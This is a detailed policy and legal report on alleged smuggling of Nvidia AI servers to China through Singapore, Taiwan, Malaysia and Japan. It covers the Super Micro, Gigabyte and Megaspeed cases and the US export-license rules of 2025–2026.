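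Shi faces 41 money laundering charges, one for each transaction. Police say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). Wei's lawyer has called the charges against Wei misguided, and Shi's lawyer said Shi was cooperating. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027. No court has ruled on the allegations.

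The number of restricted chips involved is unclear. Singapore's authorities say only that the servers "may have contained" Nvidia chips. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the 917 servers were worth just over $100 million, which averages about $109,000 each. Hsu paid Lenovo $180,000 for a single H100 baseboard, not including the rest of the server. If the $100 million total is right, many of the 917 servers probably held fewer or weaker chips than a standard eight-H100 server.

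The servers went to Malaysia, but in March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the government did not know whether they had stayed there.

### The Super Micro indictment

The largest US case involves Super Micro, which builds servers in the US and Taiwan. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the company: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

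Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company, which they call Company-1, posed as the customer for servers that brokers then sent to China. Many of the servers traveled from the US to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from 2024 onward. That figure is the value of the sales to Company-1, though press reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

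As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team noticed warning signs, put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, that Chang arranged for a friendly auditor, and that the group used false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data center space. They also allege that dummy servers stood in for the real ones during auditors' visits and during a Commerce Department end-use check in December 2025. If these allegations are true, supplier and government inspections can both fail when inspectors count machines without testing whether they work.

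Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to conspiring to violate export controls, conspiring to smuggle goods, conspiring to defraud the US and obstructing justice (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and other reports). The court will sentence Sun in September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after the defense lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang has not appeared in court. Sun's plea makes it much harder to dispute that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not settle what Liaw knew.

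Super Micro says the three defendants deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote that their alleged conduct broke company policy, and in August the company said an independent review had found no knowledge of the scheme among current senior managers. The company has cut ties with them. It still faces federal inquiries and shareholder lawsuits, according to STL.News' *Super Micro Faces New Shareholder Investigation* (2026).

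### Taiwan's inquiry and the route through Japan

A second case involving Super Micro servers began when Taiwan's coast guard found AI servers bound for China while investigating smuggling. Prosecutors in the port city of Keelung detained the first suspects in May 2026 and indicted nine people on August 24. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, surnamed Chang, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch, and the head of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor. The main charges are breach of trust and forgery.

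Buyers of these servers had to be on Nvidia's whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell. For large orders, the two companies' staff also had to inspect the site, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Flying Tiger, a Taiwanese server trading company, got onto the whitelist and ordered 130 servers through Albatron, saying it would install them in a rented data center in Taiwan.

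Nvidia and Super Micro staff inspected the data center in September 2025. Prosecutors allege that the Nvidia manager knew the space Flying Tiger had rented could not support 130 servers, kept this from colleagues and pressed for approval before the review was complete. Tom's Hardware, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Digitimes in *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, reported that ordering through the distributor, Albatron, kept Super Micro from examining Flying Tiger as closely as it might have.

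Flying Tiger received the servers in three batches:

| Batch | Servers | What prosecutors say happened |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 + 64 | 50 went to China through Indonesia and 16 went there directly |
| Third | 64 | 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong to China; 56 never left Taiwan |

Some of the defendants set up a company in Japan to receive servers, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Japan is a close US partner, and a shipment from Taiwan to a Japanese company would attract less suspicion than one to Hong Kong. Japanese authorities do not appear to have stopped any shipments. Taiwanese customs officials stopped the last 56 servers by requiring an export permit for strategic high-tech goods, and false documents in the permit application exposed the scheme, according to the news site UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*.

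The defendants who have spoken in court deny the charges. 聯合新聞網's *走私高階伺服器轉賣大陸案開庭 輝達經理喊冤* reported that the Nvidia manager told an October hearing that prosecutors had misunderstood the job and that many decisions did not rest with one person. Nvidia says it investigated thoroughly and found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged diversion. It also told Taiwanese officials that it disagreed with the charges, according to unnamed people quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees.

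The project manager at the data center company, another defendant, compared the company's role to a landlord's and said that customers often move their servers. Customers in the industry do often move servers, which is one reason a rental agreement is weak evidence of where they will stay. But the company could also see that its customer lacked the electricity to run the servers.

### The Gigabyte rack in Shanghai

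On November 27, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a Shanghai data center had a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell Ultra chips, made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds Nvidia chips into servers. Exporting this system to China has always required a US license. The rack is about two meters tall and weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said that such systems were too big to smuggle.

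Shanghai Shuoyao, a Chinese company, had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, whose filings with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name matching the GB300 rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, the Singapore company that BIS put on the Entity List that month, but Bloomberg said it had no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted hardware to the site.

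Bloomberg gave Gigabyte the number and asked who had bought the rack. Gigabyte declined to answer, citing company policy. Three days later, after its shares had fallen, its spokesman Vincent Liu told a press conference that Gigabyte had traced the number to a late-2025 shipment to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte did not name the customer or know how the rack had reached Shanghai. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) described the rack as a sample unit.

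A serial number in a loan file is good but not conclusive evidence. A borrower can pledge equipment it does not have, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that people moved serial labels from real servers to dummies. But a borrower in Shanghai would have had little reason to know the serial number of a rack delivered in Malaysia unless the rack, or at least its papers, had come to China. Gigabyte has not disputed that the rack was its own and said it should not have ended up in Shanghai.

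The same site appears in other filings. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with Blackwell chips and 32 servers with H200s. Kezhan had received an $11 million shipment described as "storage chassis" from Malaysia in May 2025, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. A third company listed older Nvidia servers made by Dell and Super Micro, and it is unclear whether these servers had US approval.

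### What Gigabyte had checked, and what it did next

Gigabyte says it obtained every permit it needed and had the customer sign an agreement not to resell the rack to restricted destinations. It also says it told customers not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. A shipment to Malaysia would not normally have needed a US license in late 2025, so the permits were probably Taiwanese. Accounts of the press conference mention no visit to the customer's site. The rack holds as many chips as nine ordinary servers, which would have required an inspection under the rules that Taiwanese prosecutors describe for Super Micro's B300 sales.

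After the discovery, Gigabyte asked the customer for an explanation. Gigabyte said it would stop all shipments to the customer if it confirmed a breach, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. It had made further small shipments to the customer after shipping the rack. By November 30, no US official or Taiwanese investigator had contacted Gigabyte. The customer is not among the seven companies that BIS listed a week earlier, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), which also reported that Gigabyte would look more closely at its buyers' origins and shareholders.

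Such background checks would catch a customer with a hidden Chinese owner, but not a genuine Malaysian company that decided to resell, which may be what happened here. Catching such a company would have required a check after delivery, such as a visit or proof of the rack's location.

### How far an assembler answers for a customer's resale

US law does not automatically hold Gigabyte responsible for what its customer does. Whoever sent the rack to China needed a license for that shipment, and Gigabyte says it was not involved. Gigabyte's own shipment to Malaysia would have broken US rules only if the customer's ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country, if the customer was on a US restricted-party list, or if Gigabyte had "knowledge" that the rack would be sent on. Whether it had knowledge depends on what it should have concluded from the order in late 2025.

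Some facts favor the company. Buyers of expensive equipment do order a single unit to test before placing a larger order, and a signed promise not to resell is a normal safeguard. Malaysia had many real data center projects, and no public evidence shows that the customer looked suspicious.

However, Gigabyte had reason to check more than a Malaysian buyer's paperwork. Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese organizations were getting restricted Nvidia chips in servers from Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro through local resellers. By early 2025, Singapore's government had said publicly that servers were going to Malaysia and perhaps beyond. The buyer also took a sample of Nvidia's best hardware and then ordered only small quantities, which is consistent with a failed trial but also with a company that never meant to build a data center.

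A supplier's legal risk rises once it learns of a violation. US rules forbid anyone to sell, service or finance a controlled item with knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Gigabyte would therefore face far greater risk if it repaired the Shanghai rack now than it did when it sold the rack. Its shipments to the customer before Bloomberg's report would be judged by what it knew at the time, while any later ones would be much harder to defend.

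A stricter standard would hold assemblers responsible whenever their products turn up in China. This would give them a strong reason to check buyers after delivery, but it would also punish careful companies for their customers' fraud and might lead assemblers to refuse small or new buyers in Southeast Asia. The existing standard is fairer to assemblers, but it rewards them for not asking questions that might reveal problems, unless the refusal to ask counts as willful avoidance.

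### Duties along the chain

The same US export rules apply to a controlled AI server whoever sells it, but companies in different positions face different pressures:

| | US supplier | Taiwanese assembler | Local distributor or reseller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main US duty | License exports that need it; refuse sales, even at home, if it knows of a planned violation | License re-exports that need it; resolve red flags | License re-exports and transfers that need it; resolve red flags |
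| Local law in these cases | US export, smuggling and fraud law | Taiwanese export permits; breach of trust and forgery | Fraud law in Singapore; breach of trust and forgery in Taiwan |
| Best information | Orders across many customers | Serial numbers and first buyer | Identity of the next buyer and source of payment |
| Strongest pressure | Prosecution and fines | Loss of Nvidia chips and access to US technology | Loss of supply; local prosecution |

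The distributor usually knows the most about the real buyer and has the least to lose, because a small trading company can close and start again under another name. Assemblers such as Gigabyte and Dell cannot do that, and they can refuse to supply a distributor that will not say where its servers go. These are practical reasons to place heavier duties on assemblers, even though they know less about the buyer.

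Nvidia can do more than any single assembler to stop diversion because it supplies all of them. If Gigabyte drops a customer, the customer can try Asus or Dell, which may not know why. The Next Web reported that Nvidia removed more than half of its Asian customers from its whitelist after the Taiwan arrests. After the November rule, Nvidia also reportedly told manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Such broad measures also cut off companies that did nothing wrong.

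Nvidia's customer records could help governments as well. On November 30, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged the company to name its Malaysian chip buyers and share what it knows about them so that authorities could monitor where the chips go.

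## The investigation of Megaspeed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, on the Entity List in November 2026. US export control agents and prosecutors, Singaporean police, Malaysian customs and Nvidia's own staff have looked into what happened to its chips. No authority had announced charges against Megaspeed by early December, and the company denies wrongdoing.

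### Who set up, financed and supplied Megaspeed

7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud computing firm with state investors, created the Singapore unit that became Megaspeed in 2023, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia*. A shell company registered in the names of two Singapore citizens now owns Megaspeed, according to Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang*. If these owners were standing in for a company based in China, Megaspeed's ultimate parent would be Chinese, and sales of advanced chips to Megaspeed since late 2023 would have needed US licenses even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia denied in October 2025 that Megaspeed had any ties to China.

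During 2024 Megaspeed's total assets rose from $32.9 million to $2.98 billion, and its liabilities from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion, according to company records cited in The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal*. Its shareholders therefore funded almost none of this growth.

Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, provided much of the money. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) summarizes 110 internal entries from 2024 and 2025 that Reuters obtained. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but that includes loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems, about $3.45 million per unit. Four months later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 249 modules of a recent Nvidia generation for about $3.78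 million each, including components. If the systems were comparable, Apex's deposits would have covered about nine-tenths of the hardware's cost, which would make Apex more like a lender than a tenant.

Speedmatrix's main supplier in these records was Aivres, the California server maker with ownership links to China's Inspur. The chip counts below assume eight chips per server and 72 per GB300 module.

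| Speedmatrix's largest orders from Aivres | Price | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |
| 249 GB300 modules, with components | $940 million | 17,900 |

These orders total about 70,000 chips and $2.5 billion. Another entry describes a $445 million agreement with Apex for 2,248 computing modules. The larger H200 order was for the same number of modules, so Megaspeed probably bought those servers for Apex to use. Reuters could not establish which orders the parties completed, who used all the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licenses that some sales may have required.

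### The investigation up to the June 2025 check

Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The New York Times gave a more specific account, repeated by Mint, in which an official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. This was weak evidence of diversion because new data centers often wait for power or cooling, but boxed servers are easy to ship elsewhere.

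Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), they suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of making false declarations when buying servers. The companies had sent the servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone elsewhere.

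In May 2025, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records, including those of indirect sales, which mattered because Megaspeed bought much of its hardware from server makers. In June, Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed.

On June 24, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US statement calls the company's chief executive. Singaporean police interviewed Huang the same day and impounded her passport. Singapore first learned of Washington's interest in Megaspeed through this inspection, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*. The two governments had therefore investigated Megaspeed separately for about four months.

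### After the check

The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, though the joint statement does not give a date. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in late 2025 Justice asked BIS to pause its own work, and that BIS had made no progress on the case since, despite having enough evidence to go ahead. Hindustan Times carried the report as *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*.

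Singapore's investigation depended on information from Super Micro, an American supplier of the servers. Singaporean officials asked US authorities for help at a meeting on July 7, 2025, and repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI from September, but received only limited assistance, according to Berita Harian's Malay-language article *MHA*. US prosecutors charged people linked to Super Micro in March 2026. US authorities may have limited their help to protect that case, but neither government has said so.

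In February 2026, Singaporean police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over the declarations. They returned her passport, but warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

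Nvidia did its own checks at 12 facilities in three countries, and in mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia had given US officials was 50,000 chips lower than trade records indicated. Nvidia then said it had found the missing hardware in other warehouses, but would not say how many chips were there. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The gap shows that Nvidia had given Washington an incomplete account of what one of its largest customers in the region had bought, but it does not prove that the chips were diverted.

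A spokesman said Nvidia had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, apart from parts that Commerce later allowed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) compares this statement with Malaysian trade records in which Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips that November. The chips probably came from the order that Speedmatrix placed in July, a month after the ban, with the server maker Aivres instead of Nvidia. That order was for almost as many chips at nearly the same price, about $45,000 each.

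Nvidia's ban may therefore have covered the Singapore company but not its subsidiaries, or not sales by Nvidia's partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut off Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. That statement is hard to reconcile with a complete ban five months earlier.

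Malaysia opened its own investigation on November 13, 2026. Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix does not need a permit to import AI chips, but since July 2025 Malaysia has required one to re-export high-performance American AI chips. Malaysian officials are checking whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country and, if so, whether the exports were legal, according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

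### Chips moved to China, or used in Southeast Asia

Some reports accuse Megaspeed of sending restricted chips to China, while others describe Chinese companies renting chips that stayed in Southeast Asia. Renting was generally lawful at the time, but sending the chips to China without a US license was not.

The best-known figure for chips sent to China comes from The Information, a technology news outlet. It reported on November 10, 2026, citing two people who know Alice Huang, that she had helped move about 240,000 chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, to Chinese firms. Reuters could not verify the report, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO's affair with alleged spy*. The chips were mostly H100s and H200s, and some reportedly served Alibaba, Tencent and smaller Chinese AI companies. The alleged network centered on Shanghai Century Litong, a company initially linked to Alice Huang's sister.

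Mint attributes about $4.6 billion of the $7.5 billion to chips imported through Megaspeed between 2023 and 2025, and another $2 billion to chips routed through Speedmatrix. If these amounts cover everything the two companies bought, the total includes chips that stayed in Malaysian data centers. It would then be closer to an upper limit on what Megaspeed could have diverted than to an estimate of what it did divert.

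The New York Times traced nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips to three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui that are tied to Alice Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026). At eight chips per server, that would be about 3,200 chips, a little over 1 percent of 240,000. There may be many more that reporters have not found.

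Some evidence links servers in China to Alice Huang but not to Megaspeed. Bloomberg reported in November that a Chinese company she founded had obtained smuggled chips for a data center in Shanghai. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who said some of the servers were first sold to Aperia Cloud Services, part of the group whose executives face fraud charges in Singapore.

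The internal records better support the account of rented computing power. They describe deposits, leases and service agreements for data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, with an Alibaba company as the customer. But as InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) noted, they do not prove that Chinese firms used the chips remotely or that any hardware reached China. Megaspeed could have rented out some servers and diverted others, so proof of a real rental business would not rule out diversion.

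### Megaspeed's denial and its audit

Megaspeed calls itself a "compliant and legal company". It says that inspections by BIS, Malaysian authorities and Nvidia found no evidence of illegal chip transfers, and that it is considering legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay*. It also says Alice Huang left the company on August 30, 2025.

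Malaysia and Singapore have contradicted parts of this account. Malaysia's trade ministry said Speedmatrix "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. Megaspeed told Bloomberg that Singapore's investigation had ended earlier in 2026 with no action against the company, but Singapore says the investigation is still open. The US has not published the results of its June 2025 check.

In November 2026 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its processors and review its compliance with export controls. Given the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case, the count would be most useful if the firm matched serial numbers against import records and tested that the machines worked. Even a complete count would not show whether Megaspeed has a Chinese parent company.

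### The Nvidia chief executive's resignation

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 after acknowledging an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang (no relation). Some US officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, but investigators have not established this and Beijing denies it. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23 after President Trump pushed for it. In those 11 days, Commerce and Justice published their account of the case, and BIS announced the remote access rule and listed Megaspeed. The scandal probably sped up at least the listing.

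### Why the listing took 17 months

A listing requires little evidence, so BIS could have listed Megaspeed soon after the June 2025 check, but it waited until November 23, 2026.

Commerce has not publicly explained why. *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), an analysis by lawyers in The Legal 500, points out that the joint statement does not mention the Entity List. The two departments instead cited their wider record, including charges against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations. BIS says it conducts all enforcement "strictly by the book".

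The Justice Department's request for a pause could explain part of the delay, because prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold off while they gather evidence. But BIS listed Megaspeed while the criminal investigation was still open, so an open case did not rule out a listing. The wider halt in new listings, which sources linked to the trade truce with Beijing, could explain the delay after October 9, 2025. Neither explains why BIS did not list Megaspeed in the 15 weeks between the check and that date, while it was still listing other companies.

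During those weeks, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask whether the bureau had been involved when Singapore stopped Alice Huang from leaving. In August 2025 Teter also asked BIS investigators for a meeting, saying that Kessler had permitted the contact. The investigators declined, and Kessler told them to keep handling the case according to the rules.

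In the following weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources, BIS staff had to send all requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval, and could not mention Megaspeed or Speedmatrix in outside communications. Such limits would slow an investigation that relied on Nvidia's sales records. But NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* pointed out that the sequence of events does not establish that Nvidia's contact caused the transfer to Justice or won the company favorable treatment. Nvidia says it contacts officials to give information and ask for guidance, and that Teter did not know of the affair when he called Kessler.

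Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay and called it frustrating because Trump had made clear that China should not get any Nvidia chip better than the older A100. But Commerce has approved the sale of about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including the more powerful H200, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*.

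Members of Congress from both parties have also blamed Commerce. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, raised concerns about Megaspeed in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as early as October 13, 2025 (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in November 2026 that the department had delayed despite repeated national security warnings that she said began in fall 2025. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, proposed the MEGA Act to restrict Megaspeed at once and force a decision on listing within 30 days, according to Freedom Bunker. When Megaspeed was listed three days later, Ricketts said Commerce still had to explain the delay to Congress. Lutnick has agreed to testify before the Senate, Mint reported.

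If BIS had listed Megaspeed and Speedmatrix in the summer of 2025, the listing would probably have blocked the $787 million of GB300 chips imported that November. These chips generally did not need a US license for export to Malaysia at the time.

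## Licenses for partner countries and for data centers with Chinese customers

Until November 19, 2026, most companies in Malaysia or Singapore could buy advanced chips without a US license, and many rented the computing power to Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now controls both the sale and the rental. For a buyer outside China that is on no US list, the license requirement depends mainly on where its ultimate parent is headquartered, which country the chips are going to, and how much computing power the data center provides to Chinese companies.

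### The parent company test and the AI Diffusion Rule

The parent company test took effect on November 17, 2023, and covers advanced chips "for an entity" that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS's regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located outside China.

In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule made this test part of a much larger system. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The US and 18 allies could buy freely. BIS would presume denial of license applications for arms-embargoed countries, Macau and companies headquartered there. All other countries needed licenses or exceptions, and each had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

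The rule also had exemptions for small orders and trusted companies. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, and approved cloud companies could build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization. Besides chips, the rule controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed AI models.

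Companies had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025. US allies and technology companies, including Nvidia, objected, and BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement left it unclear whether the parent company test still applied to the strongest chips, those in 3A090.a, because BIS had moved that test into the new worldwide license requirement. BIS had not moved the test for weaker chips, in 3A090.b. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary clearly needed a license for a weaker chip but perhaps not for Nvidia's best one.

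### The guidance of May 2026

On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the strongest chips still needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS reasoned that its promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's "new compliance requirements" had never covered this requirement, which was older than the rule. The guidance let genuine data center operators who otherwise followed the rules keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice".

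Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) points out that the 2023 test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" of the buyer's headquarters or parent. The worldwide requirement had no such condition, so BIS could penalize a seller whose customer had deceived it. The November 2026 rule removed the worldwide requirement, and Holland & Knight describes the test as back in its original section, so the seller's knowledge probably matters again for new sales.

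### Whether a gap had existed

Critics read the guidance as an admission that Commerce had failed to enforce its export controls. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argued that Commerce had left a loophole open for a year. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters report in which a single unnamed person in the chip supply chain gave an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips passing through it. FDD also pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but American and local companies were building data centers there, which could explain some of the orders.

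A BIS spokesperson said the guidance only clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". An Nvidia official told Reuters that the guidance changed nothing for the company, because Commerce had already told Nvidia about the requirement in a letter.

BIS has the better legal argument. It had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had not yet repealed any part of it, and freeing the strongest chips while controlling weaker ones would have made little sense. There may well have been a gap in practice, though. Sellers were unsure enough to ask BIS whether it still enforced the test, and CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, attributes the uncertainty to the rollback.

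Nvidia's letter shows that Commerce considered the test to be in force, but the letter bound only Nvidia. AMD, which also makes AI chips, did not answer Reuters' questions. BIS also allowed installed chips to keep running, which makes most sense if the agency suspected that some had arrived without the necessary licenses.

### The five-country license

BIS began working on a license requirement for Southeast Asia long before the Megaspeed scandal. In July 2025, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Bangkok Post, described a draft rule for Malaysia and Thailand. The final rule came 16 months later and added Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. BIS considers all five to present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

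A seller now needs a license to send an advanced chip or AI server to any of the five countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. The requirement also covers sales within each country, for example from a distributor in Kuala Lumpur to a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Some exceptions remain, including one for manufacturing, so a packaging plant in Malaysia may still be able to receive AI chips without a license.

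BIS decides each application case by case. According to The National Law Review (2026), BIS considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination's export controls work, and how closely its government cooperates with BIS on enforcement. BIS could therefore turn down a careful Malaysian company because of weaknesses in Malaysia's controls.

Buyers in some countries with older license requirements can get licenses more easily. BIS presumes approval for most destinations in groups D:1 and D:4, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). A cloud company in Vietnam, a D:1 country, therefore starts with better odds of approval than one in Malaysia.

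### The exception for American companies

The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The seller must instead report these shipments to BIS every month, by the first business day of the following month. Each report identifies the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

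Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a similar idea to Congress in June 2025, saying that allies could buy AI chips if "an approved American data centre operator" ran them. The security argument for favoring American operators is that US agencies can investigate and punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. The exception also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in all five countries, and a Malaysian company cannot earn the same treatment through good compliance.

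### Terms for the United Arab Emirates and for new countries

In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a major buyer of AI chips, a transaction needs a license unless it involves only certain preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. BIS reviews license applications with a presumption of approval. These terms are tied to a separate July 2026 rule that gave the UAE more favorable treatment in the US export control system. Unlike a buyer in Malaysia, a buyer in the UAE can therefore avoid the license through preapproval even if it is not American, and can expect approval if it has to apply.

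The Secretary of Commerce can extend the five-country requirement to other countries on the ground of an unacceptable risk of diversion, after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This standard gives Commerce a great deal of discretion. Commerce can respond quickly if traders move from Malaysia to a country without a license requirement, but investors in countries without one cannot be sure that the rules will stay the same.

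### The limit of 12 million TPP

The data center control applies everywhere outside the US, including in close allies such as Germany and Japan. A seller needs a license if it has knowledge that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives, or will give, companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips that provide this access.

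One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data center that gives Chinese companies access to 757 H100s is just under the limit, and one that provides 758 is over it. The common figure of 750 is a rounding. Newer chips reach the limit in much smaller numbers, as these calculations by lawyers in the National Law Review show:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
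|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300-generation chips (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The limit is low for a commercial data center. The 17,544 GB300 chips that Megaspeed imported in November 2025 had a combined TPP of about 947 million, or 79 times the limit. The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive every year without a license. But that allowance counted chips shipped to one buyer in a year, while the new limit counts the computing power that Chinese companies can use, regardless of who owns the chips or when they arrived.

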